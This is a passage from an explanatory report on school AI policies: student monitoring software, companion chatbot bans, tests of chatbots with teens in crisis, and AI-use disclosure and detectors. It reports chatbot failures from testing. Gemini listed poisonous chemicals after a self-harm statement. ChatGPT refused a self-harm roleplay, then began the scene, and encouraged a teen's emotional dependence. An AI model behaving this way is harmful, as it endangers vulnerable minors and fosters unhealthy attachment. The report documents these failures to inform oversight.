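A Tennessee case from August 2023 shows how little discretion a school may have, though it involved messages to friends rather than a chatbot. Friends had teased a 13-year-old girl about her complexion by calling her Mexican, and she replied with a joke about killing Mexicans on Thursday. Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, she was strip-searched and couldn't talk to them until the next day. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that he wished the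 school had treated it as "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment." But a Tennessee law passed that year requires anyone at a school who learns of a threat of mass violence to report it to the police immediately, so a school that reads a joke as such a threat can't send the student to a counselor instead.

Alerts can also lead to hospitalization. In Polk County, Florida, the school safety program received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, and roughly one in seven (72) led to involuntary hospitalization under a state law on mental health emergencies. Supporters could argue that the software found dozens of children in serious danger. Sam Boyd, an attorney at the Southern Poverty Law Center, said that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging. It's hard to tell how often the alerts helped without knowing how those students fared afterward.

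### Protecting students without silencing them

The case for reviewing conversations is that students sometimes write about dangers they haven't mentioned to any adult. Lawrence officials say monitoring there detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. At a Florida high school that was piloting Lightspeed Alert, a student journalist learned that two students had typed something threatening about a teacher and then deleted it. The software caught the deleted text, which a teacher walking around the room could not be relied on to notice, and adults removed the students about five minutes later.

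*The chatbot murder guide* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026) reports that the person who carried out Canada's deadliest school shooting in almost four decades had consulted a chatbot for months beforehand. This is a strong argument for having someone read dangerous conversations, but a weaker one for school monitoring, which can help only if the person uses a school account or device. Otherwise, the chatbot company decides whether to report the conversations.

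Even a false alarm can be useful. In Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, Chele Pierce, a high school counselor in Vancouver, Washington, said that alerts give her a chance to meet students she might not know yet. This benefit depends on the counselor having time to talk and the student not experiencing the conversation as an interrogation.

Critics worry that students who know they are being watched will stop asking for help, at least where an adult could see it. According to the same article, nearly 2,200 students in the Vancouver district, about 10 percent of enrollment, were the subject of a Gaggle alert in one year, as were about one in four students at its arts school. One student there had to see the principal over a short story with a mildly violent scene. Nearly everyone at a school like that must know someone Gaggle has flagged, and some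 have probably become more careful about what they write.

That evidence is indirect, though, and doesn't establish that students became less likely to seek help, or that those who avoided school accounts found no one else to talk to. The survey finding on personal chats can support either side. Among students who talk to chatbots about personal matters, 31 percent use school technology even though monitoring is almost universal, but most apparently do it elsewhere, perhaps to avoid being watched, or perhaps just because their phones are closer.

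The evidence that monitoring protects students isn't much stronger. O'Daffer and Bloss point to a "dearth of research on efficacy," which leaves districts to weigh rescue stories from officials and vendors against stories of harm from students and their lawyers. False alarms are better documented than lives saved or students silenced. This seems a good reason to keep alerts narrow and send them to a counselor first where the law allows, but it doesn't justify ignoring a message like the one in DeLand.

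Students who have only a school device are also monitored more than classmates with their own laptops, and they are largely the same students whom a block on school devices affects most. O'Daffer and Bloss add that biased algorithms may flag students from historically marginalized groups more often. Ray and Boitey, in *AI surveillance in schools raises safety and equity concerns*, also examine how monitoring affects trust and racial equity.

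New York City's written policy is more restrictive. Its ban on using AI to monitor behavior, read literally, would rule out AI software that scans students' messages for signs of trouble, though a district lawyer might distinguish between monitoring behavior and detecting an emergency.

Families who want to judge a monitoring program may struggle to get the facts. In August 2025, current and former Lawrence students sued their district, alleging that its searches violated their constitutional rights to free speech and privacy. The district had stopped using Gaggle that summer, but The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence schools no longer using Gaggle* (2025) reported that it had switched to a seemingly similar product, ManagedMethods. The school board never voted on the switch. Student journalists had asked for records about both programs, and in July 2026 a judge ordered the district to pay $113,000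 in legal fees and costs for violating the state's open records law (Lawrence Journal-World, *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees*).

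## Emotional support, companion chatbots and crises

Most school AI rules deal with schoolwork, but students also tell chatbots that they are lonely, have stopped eating or want to die. Rules about essays don't help a teacher who finds one of these conversations, and few districts seem to have written guidance for that situation.

### What the policies cover

New York City's ban on companion chatbots is an exception. It applies even in high school, where students may use some other AI tools. The NYC Mayor's Office announced the ban in one sentence without defining "companion chatbots," and the school system's web page about the policy doesn't mention it. Education Week describes companion chatbots in terms of the mental health support they offer students.

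The missing definition matters because some apps are built to act as a friend or romantic partner, while other chatbots become companions through use. TechRepublic points out that ChatGPT is a general-purpose product, but a 15-year-old can still talk to it about her breakup every night for a month. If New York's ban covers only apps built for companionship, it misses ChatGPT, the chatbot students use most. If the ban also covers how students use a chatbot, a web filter can't enforce that part, because the address is the same whether a student asks about a breakup or photosynthesis.

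New York City Public Schools also reserves "counseling, crisis intervention, and therapeutic support" for qualified staff. The rule is one of the limits on staff use of AI, so it clearly stops a counselor from having a chatbot counsel a student. It doesn't cover what a teacher should do if a student in one of the high school pilots writes in a writing program that she has been hurting herself, though most teachers would presumably call the counselor anyway.

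Pennsylvania gives teachers more help, though only as advice. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *AI Companions* lists five warning signs: a student pulls away from the people close to her, drops her hobbies, has mood changes, gets worse grades, or would rather deal with AI than with people. It advises teachers who see these signs to follow the school's referral procedure, tell the family, and recommend that they talk to a health care professional or the school's mental health staff. Only the last sign involves chatbots. The other four could equally point to depression, bullying or a divorce, but that hardly matters if the referral is the same.

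The state's classroom suggestions are more debatable. The state recommends an open, non-judgmental discussion of what students feel more comfortable asking a bot than a person, which seems sensible. It also suggests that classes take companion bots for a "test drive" to learn how they work. A teacher in New York City couldn't do that, and a teacher elsewhere would need a district-approved companion service that accepts students of that age.

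There doesn't seem to be any count of how many school AI policies cover emotional use. Britten's study of 122 policies sorts them mainly by how freely students may use AI for learning. The nearest measure is what schools teach their staff, which the Center for Democracy & Technology asked about in its 2025 survey. Laird and colleagues report the share of teachers whose training or information on AI covered each topic:

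| Topic | Teachers |
|---|---|
| Using AI tools effectively | 29% |
| General risks, such as bias and inaccuracy | 22% |
| Detecting AI-generated work | 18% |
| Responding to suspected cheating | 15% |
| Responding when AI use seems to harm a student's well-being | 11% |

Forty-eight percent of the teachers had received some AI training from their school or district, but only 11 percent had received training that covered well-being. More teachers than that could probably handle a crisis, since they can learn to refer a distressed student in training that never mentions AI. Still, judging by these figures, schools seem to have worried more about cheating than about well-being.

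### How many students confide in chatbots

Forty-two percent of the high school students surveyed by Laird and colleagues said that "they or a friend of theirs" had used AI for mental health support in the past school year. Forty-two percent also said this about using AI as a friend or companion, and 42 percent about using it to escape from real life. Nineteen percent said it about a romantic relationship. K-12 Dive (2025) reported the first three uses in one sentence with a single 42 percent, which could be misread as a combined total.

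The words "or a friend" make a large difference. A student who has never confided in a chatbot should answer yes if one friend has. If a share *p* of students use AI for mental health support, and each student knows about the habits of *k* friends, the share answering yes is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k* + 1).

For 42 percent to answer yes, the share of students who are users themselves (*p*) would be about 24 percent if each student knows whether one friend is a user, 13 percent with three friends and 9 percent with five. These figures are probably too low, because the formula treats friends as a random mix of students. Friends tend to resemble each other, so users cluster together and fewer non-users have a friend to report. The true share could be anywhere from about a tenth of students to the full 42 percent.

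The question's wording is useful because some teenagers who wouldn't admit to asking a chatbot about depression will say that they "or a friend" did. The answers show that the practice is familiar in high schools, but a district shouldn't use the 42 percent figure to estimate how many of its own students need help.

Other surveys don't settle the number because they measure different things. Common Sense Media (2025) says that three in four teenagers use AI for companionship, a category that includes emotional and mental health support. Another of its surveys, cited by TechRepublic, found that 33 percent of teenagers who use AI companions had at least once chosen one over a person for a serious conversation. The share of all teenagers would be smaller.

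The Center for Democracy & Technology's figure of 31 percent for personal chats on school technology is a share of the students who have personal chats with AI, not of all students. Only 67 percent of all students had any back-and-forth conversations with AI, so the 31 percent is at most about 21 percent of all students. The figure also doesn't measure how many students get counseling from a chatbot their school chose, because "personal" means anything other than schoolwork, including a chat about basketball, and opening ChatGPT on a school laptop counts as using school technology.

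In the survey, students were much more likely to report these uses if their school used AI heavily. About a quarter of students who reported no more than one use of AI in their classes said that they or a friend had turned to it for mental health support, compared with about six in ten of those who reported four to six uses. The report's subtitle calls schools' embrace of AI "connected to" increased risks, and K-12 Dive wrote that the more a school uses AI, the more "prone" students are to such problems.

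This is a correlation, and there are good reasons to doubt that classroom AI causes most of it. Students reported how much their schools used AI, and a student who uses chatbots constantly is more likely to notice them in class and to have friends who use them too. Some people also tick more boxes than others on any survey. Across the same groups of students, the share who had heard of a deepfake of someone connected with their school rose from 16 to 61 percent, and a teacher's use of AI is unlikely to cause an increase that large. The survey can't rule out a smaller effect, in which students who get used to asking a chatbot about schoolwork become more comfortable asking it about their parents.

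### How Gemini handled students in distress

In January 2026, Common Sense Media published its test of the version of Gemini that schools give students. The testers posed as students, using accounts that the school settings marked as under 18. They tried short exchanges and longer ones in which the signs of trouble came out gradually. The report refers to 13 common mental health topics but lists 12, from anxiety and ADHD to psychosis and suicide.

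Gemini could recognize some clear signs of crisis in a brief chat but did worse in long conversations. In one, the tester mentioned seeing and hearing things and getting secret messages through the media, and Gemini didn't connect these signs. In another, it correctly identified symptoms of psychosis, then dropped the subject when the tester wrote, "there's nothing wrong with me." It sometimes described symptoms of ADHD as a "superpower."

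The testers also found that Gemini would give a warning and then undermine it. It cautioned against staying up all night, then gave advice on caffeine. After one tester made a statement about self-harm, Gemini responded appropriately, but in the next exchange it listed poisonous household chemicals. Each answer might look acceptable on its own, so a test made up of single questions can miss this kind of failure.

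The school version did better on relationships, consistently telling students that it was a computer and refusing romantic and sexual roleplay. It also ended conversations it classified as unsafe, so students had to start a new chat to continue. Common Sense Media counts this as a strength because Gemini's safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer. But when a student is in crisis, the conversation can end without anyone at school learning that it took place.

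Common Sense Media mostly describes these failures through examples and words such as "sometimes," so the test is better evidence that they happen than of how often they happen. Its earlier test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, run with Stanford's Brainstorm Lab, found a similar pattern. Common Sense Media reported in November 2025 that the four chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm but still failed to recognize other conditions.

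The most important finding for schools is that administrators can decide who gets Gemini but can't switch off conversations about mental health, which students can have at any hour. A district that wants only counselors to do counseling can say so in its handbook, but it can enforce that rule in the software only by turning Gemini off altogether. Google plans to leave Gemini off until an administrator turns it on, which makes the decision more deliberate but still doesn't let administrators block only mental health conversations.

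### Crises in a search box

A student can get an AI's advice about a crisis by typing a question into Google, without confiding in a chatbot. In July 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) published a test of Google's AI search answers, based on more than 2,600 searches from accounts its researchers had set up with SafeSearch for users aged 11 and 15.

The answers missed clear signs of suicidal thinking, reinforced paranoia and validated disordered eating. Some recommended an eating disorder helpline whose number had been permanently disconnected since 2023. The helpline error is probably the easiest to fix, because Google could show a helpline from a list that someone checks. Common Sense Media similarly recommends that Google standardize its responses to searches about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders.

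These findings matter even to schools that have removed every chatbot, because they could not turn off only the AI answers in Google search. A search also gives Google less context than a conversation does. "How long can you go without eating" could come from a student with an eating disorder, one about to fast for Ramadan, or one writing a report on polar explorers. This ambiguity makes some mistakes understandable, but it is also a reason to show a plain list of links, or a working helpline, instead of a confident answer.

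Google disputed the report on its search features, according to eWeek, and the tester has interests of its own. The Youth AI Safety Institute, the part of Common Sense Media that ran the search test, takes money from philanthropy and industry, including makers of some of the products it evaluates, but says it keeps complete editorial independence. The July announcement doesn't name the companies, so readers can't use it to compare vendors' ratings with their donations. Common Sense Media also campaigns for limits on children's technology, which could make its ratings harsher. The harsh results for Google and OpenAI at least don't look like favors to either company. The institute began publishing in May 2026, so its funding disclosure doesn't directly cover the January test of Gemini.

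### OpenAI's rules for teenagers

OpenAI has published more detailed rules than schools have on how a chatbot should treat a troubled teenager. In December 2025, it added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out four commitments: put safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, encourage offline relationships and trusted resources, treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and be transparent about what to expect.

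Under the principles, ChatGPT should take extra care with subjects such as self-harm, disordered eating, drugs and requests to keep unsafe behavior secret. If a conversation becomes risky, it should offer safer alternatives and encourage teenagers to seek support from someone they trust. If danger is imminent, it should urge them to contact emergency services or a crisis line.

OpenAI updated the rules when it launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. With users under 18, ChatGPT should not:

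- use romantic language or suggest that it has personal feelings for the user;
- encourage emotional dependence;
- claim to be conscious or imply that it has a body;
- take part in first-person sexual or violent roleplay, even if nothing in it is graphic;
- help a minor hide symptoms from a trusted caregiver.

These rules would stop ChatGPT from acting as a girlfriend but still let it talk about sadness, and the commitment to encourage offline support implies that it will. OpenAI describes the principles as its "intended model behavior," so they are a training target that a model can fail to meet.

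OpenAI has also begun to add evaluations for users under 18 to its system cards, which report its tests of each model. The evaluations cover self-harm, eating disorders, violence, sexual content, and age-restricted goods and services. They give outsiders something to check, but a model's score wouldn't show parents whether break reminders or other features around the model work. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) credits the company for the evaluations but objects that it has published no safety data on individual features.

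The institute's own test offers an unusual comparison, because it had run its prompts on teenagers' accounts shortly before the launch and could repeat them afterward. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of its 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. Testers then counted what ChatGPT's answers contained:

| The answer | Before launch | After launch |
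|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teen to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teen to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The institute emphasizes the declines, and some of them are worrying. The share of answers with a hotline fell from 63 to 3 percent on prompts about depression, and from 88 to 77 percent on prompts about suicide and self-harm. But the number of answers with any resource fell by about six across the 201 prompts, which could easily be chance. More answers also pointed to a trusted adult, which is the change a school would most want to see.

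Before the launch, almost every answer to these prompts contained a follow-up question, often about whether the teenager felt faint or had trouble breathing. Afterward, only 13 percent did. OpenAI may have cut the questions to stop ChatGPT from prolonging conversations, though many answers still ended with an offer to keep talking. Keeping conversations short is reasonable when a teenager is bored, but it is a poor reason to leave out questions about her symptoms when she has taken pills.

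ChatGPT followed some of the new rules better than others. It refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay. When asked to play out a scene in which a woman threatens herself with a gun, it refused, then began the scene in the next sentence. It said its favorite color was "probably deep blue." When a tester wrote that her friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me," the same reply it had given before the launch. ChatGPT reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when a tester described a risk from another person, but rarely when the risk was the tester's attachment to ChatGPT.

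Some of this may be hard to train out of a product that also aims to be pleasant. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, pointed out at the launch that teenagers can make the chatbot's style warmer and more enthusiastic. Teenagers may become attached to a warm chatbot even if it never claims to have feelings.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), OpenAI rejected the institute's conclusions, saying the tests didn't reflect how its safeguards for teenagers work. More than a dozen newly linked test accounts had produced no alerts to parents, and OpenAI objected that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can be sent. The institute replied that some had been linked that long. It also concedes that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing,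 so the teen mode may not have caused the differences in the table.

### Whether a chatbot should answer

Schools and vendors want different things from a chatbot when a student says she has stopped eating. Schools generally want it to close the subject and refer her to a person. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to respond with care and encourage her to talk to a person. Gemini also discusses the subject, and schools can't change that.

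One reason for a school to limit its chatbot to referrals is that it already has staff to support students. A counselor can notice that a student has lost weight, ask her friends about her, call her mother and check on her again later that week. Common Sense Media argues that there is "no educational justification" for sending students to AI instead, and warns that a school may be legally responsible if the tool it supplied gives a student in crisis bad advice. There is also a practical reason for a chatbot to give a referral and stop. In tests, Gemini did best with clear signs in short chats and worse as conversations went on. Even a chatbot that answers fairly well carries a risk, because a student who feels a little better at midnight may not go to the counselor in the morning.

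Vendors can reply that counselors aren't available at night. Some students also won't talk to an adult, at least at first. In the Center for Democracy & Technology survey, 38% of students said it was easier to talk to AI than to their parents, according to K-12 Dive. A student who describes a problem and gets a refusal may conclude that she shouldn't have mentioned it, or may try a companion app with fewer rules. Most sadness also isn't a crisis, and if a chatbot sent every student with a bad grade to a counselor, students would soon learn to ignore the advice. ChatGPT already offered a crisis resource for 27 of the Youth AI Safety Institute's 30 prompts about ADHD, though the psychiatrists judged that none of the 30 needed one.

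The best evidence for letting chatbots answer comes from the same critical report. In a conversation about an eating disorder, ChatGPT refused to give a minimum number of calories or help hide the behavior from the tester's mother. It identified a stopped period, near-fainting and a fluttering heartbeat as signs of physical danger, and repeatedly told her to tell her mother and see a pediatrician. If it had ended the discussion at the first mention of dieting, it could not have responded to those symptoms.

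These tests can't show which approach helps more, because the "students" were adult testers and the results measure only what the chatbots wrote, not what a teenager did next. The answer depends largely on whether students who are told to talk to their school counselor actually go, and on whether a few caring paragraphs beforehand make them more or less likely to. The American Psychological Association, which reviewed an early draft of OpenAI's rules, takes a middle position. It thinks adolescents might benefit from AI tools if they also have enough human contact and adult supervision, but TechRepublic reports that it advises parents not to treat general-purpose chatbots as a substitute for professional care.

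The school's case for referring students on school accounts to a counselor seems stronger during the school day, when the counselor is in the building. It is weaker at night, when the account still works but the student would have to wait until morning to see the counselor. At any hour, a sensible design would answer briefly, ask whether the student is safe, and then bring in a person.

At least two products already work roughly this way. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) describes more than 3,100 exchanges with five AI therapy apps. Two of them, Alongside and Sonar, are provided to students by schools and back up the AI with human staff. When testers simulated a crisis, a trained person from each service phoned the test account's guardian within 15 minutes. The Nightly's *Some AI mental health apps are harmful for kids, says report* reports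 that Alongside was rated low risk and Sonar minimal risk. Wysa, a popular app that teenagers can download themselves, had no such human oversight and was rated an unacceptable risk. The other two apps disappeared from app stores during the testing, and their users received no warning or referral elsewhere.

Staffing such a service costs money, and calling a guardian helps only if the guardian is safe. One persona in the ChatGPT test was a 14-year-old who lived with an abusive father and feared what would happen if he found out how she felt. A counselor who knew the family might call someone other than the father.

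A ban on companion chatbots could also keep out Alongside and Sonar, the two products that did best in testing. New York City's rule probably covers both if it applies to any chatbot that offers students mental health support. A district writing its own ban could avoid this by exempting services that, in a crisis, put a trained person in touch with the student or her family.

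## Disclosure of AI use in schoolwork

The most common kind of policy in Britten's study lets students use AI with a teacher's permission and requires them to credit it. The teacher has to rely on the student's account of what the chatbot did. That account is hard to check, and some rules give students good reasons to leave things out.

### What students have to disclose

A disclosure can cover whether the student used AI, which tool she used, for which step of the work, and her prompts, meaning the instructions she typed. Districts ask for different combinations:

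- Lexington requires "proper attribution to the specific AI Tool(s) used," as for a book or an encyclopedia. The rule is in *Student Use of AI Tools* (2026), which the district revised in July.
- Chicago requires students to "cite the use of GenAI in their academic work" and to "specify how they used it," according to Chicago Public Schools' *AI Guidance for Students*.
- District 64 wants a short explanation at the end of the assignment of "how and why they used it and what prompts they used."

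If one student has ChatGPT fix her commas and another gets her main argument from it, both could probably submit the same bibliography entry under Lexington's rule. In Chicago, their disclosures would have to differ, and in District 64 the teacher would also see their prompts. But a student who works with a chatbot all evening may type 40 prompts, and a teacher with 150 students won't read them all.

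Districts also disagree about whether students should cite AI. District 64 refers students to standard academic style guides for citing AI as a source. Dysart Unified School District's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Guidelines* tell students never to cite it as one, because AI can generate convincing but false information. Both rules make sense if "citing" can mean either supporting a fact or acknowledging help. A chatbot is a poor source for checking a fact, but acknowledging its use shows the teacher who did the work. For example, a student might need to cite a book for the date of an assassination and add a note that Gemini suggested her topic. Lexington's rule treats AI like any other source, so it doesn't distinguish between these two uses.

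New York City Public Schools' public page on its 2026–27 AI policy has no rule on disclosing AI use in homework, though most of the city's students can still use AI at home.

### Color scales for assignments

Some districts use traffic-light colors to show how much AI an assignment allows. Dysart has a scale for grades 5 to 12. District 128's *AI in D128* (2026), from Palos Heights, Illinois, has one for grades 3 to 8, which covers the AI features of Canva, the only AI tools the district approves for students. New York's withdrawn draft used the colors for kinds of use, such as grading or brainstorming, so a student couldn't have used it to check how much AI an assignment allowed.

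| Color | Dysart | District 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | No AI. Every assignment is red unless the teacher says otherwise. | No AI for this task |
| Yellow | Only the uses the teacher names, such as grammar checks. Students must be ready to explain how and when they used AI. | Only with the teacher's explicit directions and direct supervision. Students disclose AI graphics or layouts as the teacher directs. |
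| Green | AI is part of the assignment, on the teacher's terms. | Students may use approved design features on their own, under general supervision. |

The best feature of Dysart's scale is that an assignment defaults to red if the teacher forgets to mention AI. The district adds that "uncertainty is not a justification for use." This is strict, but at least students can tell without asking whether they may use AI.

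The yellow level still leaves much unclear. Dysart lists using AI to "draft, brainstorm and generate starting points" as appropriate, but students may not use it to write full essay drafts or conclusions. An outline with a topic sentence for each paragraph falls between the two. The color helps only if the teacher also explains what students are meant to practice in the assignment. Similarly, under the California Department of Education's model policy, teachers should explain the purpose and reasoning behind their expectations, which may vary by assignment.

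### Where disclosure breaks down

A disclosure rule works only if teachers say what AI use an assignment allows, and students keep track of their use and report it honestly. Teachers also have to check often enough that lying is risky.

The first step often fails because instructions about AI are missing or contradictory. *Is Your School's Approach to AI Too Flexible?* (Arnett, 2026) describes a student whose English teacher never mentions AI. Her math teacher guides her through using it on problems. Her social studies teacher reminds the class that AI is banned, but she can tell that AI wrote the test. Under Lexington's policy, she could not use AI in the English class, because students need express permission for each assignment. California's model policy addresses the social studies case by asking teachers to disclose their own AI use.

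Keeping track of AI use is hard because students may not think of a tool as AI. Zi Shi, a high school junior near Cleveland, used the writing assistant Grammarly to clean up an English assignment that he says he wrote himself. The detection program GPTZero flagged it as possibly AI-generated, according to NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025), and his teacher suggested that Grammarly might be the reason. Under a definition like Ohio's, which leaves out grammar suggestions, he might have had nothing to disclose.

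Honest reporting is probably the weakest step. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examined nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's program. Applicants had to sign a statement that they hadn't used generative AI, but in the 2025 cycle 56 percent submitted at least one essay that was probably mostly AI-written. The applicants were adults competing for places under a ban, so the figure doesn't carry over to tenth-grade homework. But the program wasn't screening essays with detection software, and a signature alone evidently did little to prevent AI use.

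Schools have little time to check students' AI use. Staff at East Side Community School in Manhattan were holding multiple meetings a week with students they suspected of misusing AI, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s Education Dept. is releasing a long-awaited AI policy* (2026).

### How accurate AI detectors are

More than 40 percent of teachers in grades 6 to 12 had used an AI detector in the previous school year, according to a national poll cited by NPR. These programs use patterns in a text's wording to estimate whether AI wrote it.

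The best current AI detectors deserve their reputation for false accusations much less than the early ones did. Researchers can measure false positives by testing detectors on text from before ChatGPT, which people almost certainly wrote. Epoch AI, a research group, did this with three commercial detectors, and The Decoder reported the results. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used summaries of academic papers.

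| Test | Human writing | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Isley and colleagues | Master's applicants, with at least five essays each | GPTZero 0.8% of applicants, Pangram 0.3% |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages of blogs, fiction and scientific writing | GPTZero and Pangram none, Originality.ai 3.8% |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 paper summaries from 2013–15 | GPTZero and Pangram none |

None of this writing came from schoolchildren, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. If the passages were independent, zero errors in 495 is still consistent with a true error rate as high as about 3/495, or 0.6 percent. At that rate, a teacher whose 150 students each write eight essays a year without AI would get about seven false flags among the 1,200 essays. At Originality.ai's 3.8 percent, she would get about 46.

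AI detectors vary widely in accuracy. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found near-zero error rates for Pangram, while open-source detectors misclassified up to 78 percent of human text. According to Chicago Booth's account of the same research, the commercial tools lost accuracy on passages under 50 words, so even a good detector is a poor way to check a short homework answer.

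Evidence is mixed on whether AI detectors flag the work of students who are still learning English more often than that of native speakers. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) cites an earlier test in which detectors flagged more than 60 percent of essays by non-native speakers and less than 10 percent of those by native speakers. Isley and colleagues found no such difference for international applicants. Detectors have probably improved, but someone applying to a master's program in English writes very differently from a ninth-grader who arrived in the country last year.

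Detectors create a more serious problem for disclosure rules when they flag AI help that the teacher allowed. Karr and colleagues had AI improve the prose of summaries that people had written. Pangram flagged 64 to 80 percent of the edited versions, and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49 percent. The detectors were in a sense right, because the instructions asked for rewriting, not just punctuation fixes, and AI had chosen some of the words. But a detector's score can't show whether the teacher permitted the help or whose ideas the text contains. Disguised AI text mostly escapes detection, so a student who openly used permitted help can be more likely to be flagged than one who cheated and disguised the AI text.

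An AI detector is most useful on work submitted without a disclosure, because a teacher learns nothing new from a flag if the student has already written that AI edited her second draft.

Teachers' judgment isn't an obvious substitute for disclosure. In an experiment by Isley and colleagues, admissions officers rated how likely 100 essays were to be AI-written. Given one AI essay and one human essay, their ratings would rank the AI essay as more likely to be AI-written about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Teachers may do better because they know how their students usually write.

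### What districts do with detector scores

District 128 says that AI detectors "should not be the sole factor" in decisions about discipline, penalties or allegations of misconduct. Chicago Public Schools' *Guidance for Educators & Staff* recommends caution with detectors and puts more weight on the writing process, the student's progress and direct conversation. Broward County, Florida, is paying more than $550,000 over three years for Turnitin, a plagiarism checker that now includes AI detection. An official there told NPR that the tool is for conversation and feedback, "not grading." Turnitin tells schools not to act against a student based on its score alone.

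Requiring that an AI-detection score be "not the sole factor" protects students less than it seems to. A teacher who has just seen a high score will probably read the essay suspiciously and find something odd in it. Her impression then counts as a second factor, even though the score influenced it.

Teachers don't always follow district advice on AI detectors. Prince George's County in Maryland advises its teachers not to rely on detectors and doesn't pay for any. In September 2025, one of its teachers used one anyway and lowered the grade of Ailsa Ostovitz, a 17-year-old, on an assignment about the music she listens to. The program had given a 30.76 percent probability that she had used AI. Ostovitz wrote to the teacher to ask for a check with a second detector but got no reply. Her mother met the teacher in mid-November and learned that the teacher had never seen the message. The mother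 said that after the meeting the teacher no longer believed Ostovitz had used AI.

NPR doesn't name the detector. GPTZero's chief executive says that a score under 50 percent means a person more likely wrote the text. Turnitin's score estimates how much of the text AI generated, and the company warns that scores of 20 percent or lower are less reliable. A teacher who sees a score of 30 percent can't interpret it without knowing which kind of score it is, because it would suggest a human author in GPTZero but mean in Turnitin that AI generated almost a third of the essay, by the program's estimate.

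Chicago's review procedure might have prevented most of what happened to Ostovitz. Under it, schools should generally let a student explain and make reasonable efforts to reach her parents before assigning consequences. This takes staff time, but Ostovitz now spends extra time too, about half an hour per assignment, running her work through several detectors and rewriting the sentences they flag.

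### Accusatory wording and hidden use

Students may also hide AI use because of how a rule is worded. In *Wording Matters*, Mehreen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 694 policy documents from 101 American universities and found nine recurring rules. They then interviewed 20 students and 20 faculty members. The study covers only universities.

One of the nine rules is that "passing off AI-generated content as your own constitutes academic dishonesty." Another holds students accountable for any inaccurate, biased or unethical AI content they submit. The researchers found that wording like the first can lead students to hide their AI use, while wording like the second encourages them to take responsibility for it. One student, discussing the dishonesty rule, said, "I pretend that I generate everything by myself." Another expected an instructor to grade more critically if a student disclosed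 using AI. But a student whose instructor had encouraged AI use and asked only for correct citations described crediting AI as routine.

This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers didn't give similar groups differently worded rules and count the disclosures. Each student discussed three or four rules of their own choosing, and the paper links only four of the 20 students to worries about stigma from rules that treat AI use as misconduct. The two rules above also differ in more than tone, since one concerns authorship and the other accuracy. And an instructor who writes a friendly rule is probably friendlier about AI in general, so students may be responding more to the instructor than to the rule's wording.

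The students and faculty brought up disclosure more than any other rule. Several students called it the easiest way to credit AI, but some faculty found the disclosures uninformative. "It's just not enough to say I use the tool," one said, because instructors also need to know what it contributed.

There doesn't seem to be a comparable study of school students, but their schools' policies do use accusatory wording. In Lexington, failing to meet any of the policy's requirements counts as cheating, plagiarism or academic dishonesty, with discipline "up to and including expulsion." Read literally, that includes forgetting to name a tool the teacher had allowed. The district presumably wouldn't expel anyone for this, but a 13-year-old who remembers the omission the next morning has little reason to report it.

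The closest school-age evidence comes from John Grady, who teaches at Shaker Heights High School in Ohio. When GPTZero gives an essay more than a 50 percent likelihood of AI use, he checks how long the student spent writing and how many edits she made. If she did little of either, he asks her to talk about why the essay was flagged. He told NPR that about 75 percent of students who had used AI admit it, and they then rewrite the essay for less credit. He can't really know that percentage, because some of those who deny it may be lying and others may be innocent. Still, many of his students apparently confess when the penalty is mild and he begins by asking a question. A district could build on this by penalizing students who disclose AI use late much less than those who conceal it.

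### Study modes and records of the help given

Chatbot companies have mostly tried to change what students ask for, through features such as Google's Guided Learning and OpenAI's Study Mode and homework reminders. These features could reduce how much AI-written work students hand in. They do much less for disclosure, because a teacher can't tell from the finished essay which mode the student used.

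Students can leave Guided Learning at any time, so Common Sense Media concludes that it works only for those who already want to engage. The mode also wrote whole essays in testing, so a student could truthfully report using only Guided Learning for an essay that AI wrote.

Teachers need a record of the help students get from AI. OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT for Teens does not mention one for teachers. Administrators can read Gemini transcripts on school accounts, and some school chatbots show conversations to teachers, but neither record covers a chatbot on a student's personal account.

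A document's revision history, which Grady checks, may be the most widely useful record, though it has nothing to do with AI. It shows how a text grew over time. Three paragraphs that appear in one second came from somewhere else, but the history can't show whether the source was a chatbot or the student's own notes. Slow typing also proves little, since a student can copy text from a phone by hand.

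Mehreen and colleagues propose combining the two kinds of record. The instructor would choose the rules for an assignment, and students would write in a program with a built-in AI assistant that logs every exchange and links it to the submitted work. If something seemed to conflict with the rules, the program would suggest asking the instructor. The researchers acknowledge that students might feel watched. The log also would not record any AI use outside the program.

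### Checking a disclosure statement

Suppose a tenth-grader has written an essay on the causes of the First World War. Her teacher allowed AI for choosing a topic and for feedback, but not for drafting. She wrote in an online document with a revision history, used Gemini on her school account, and attached this statement:

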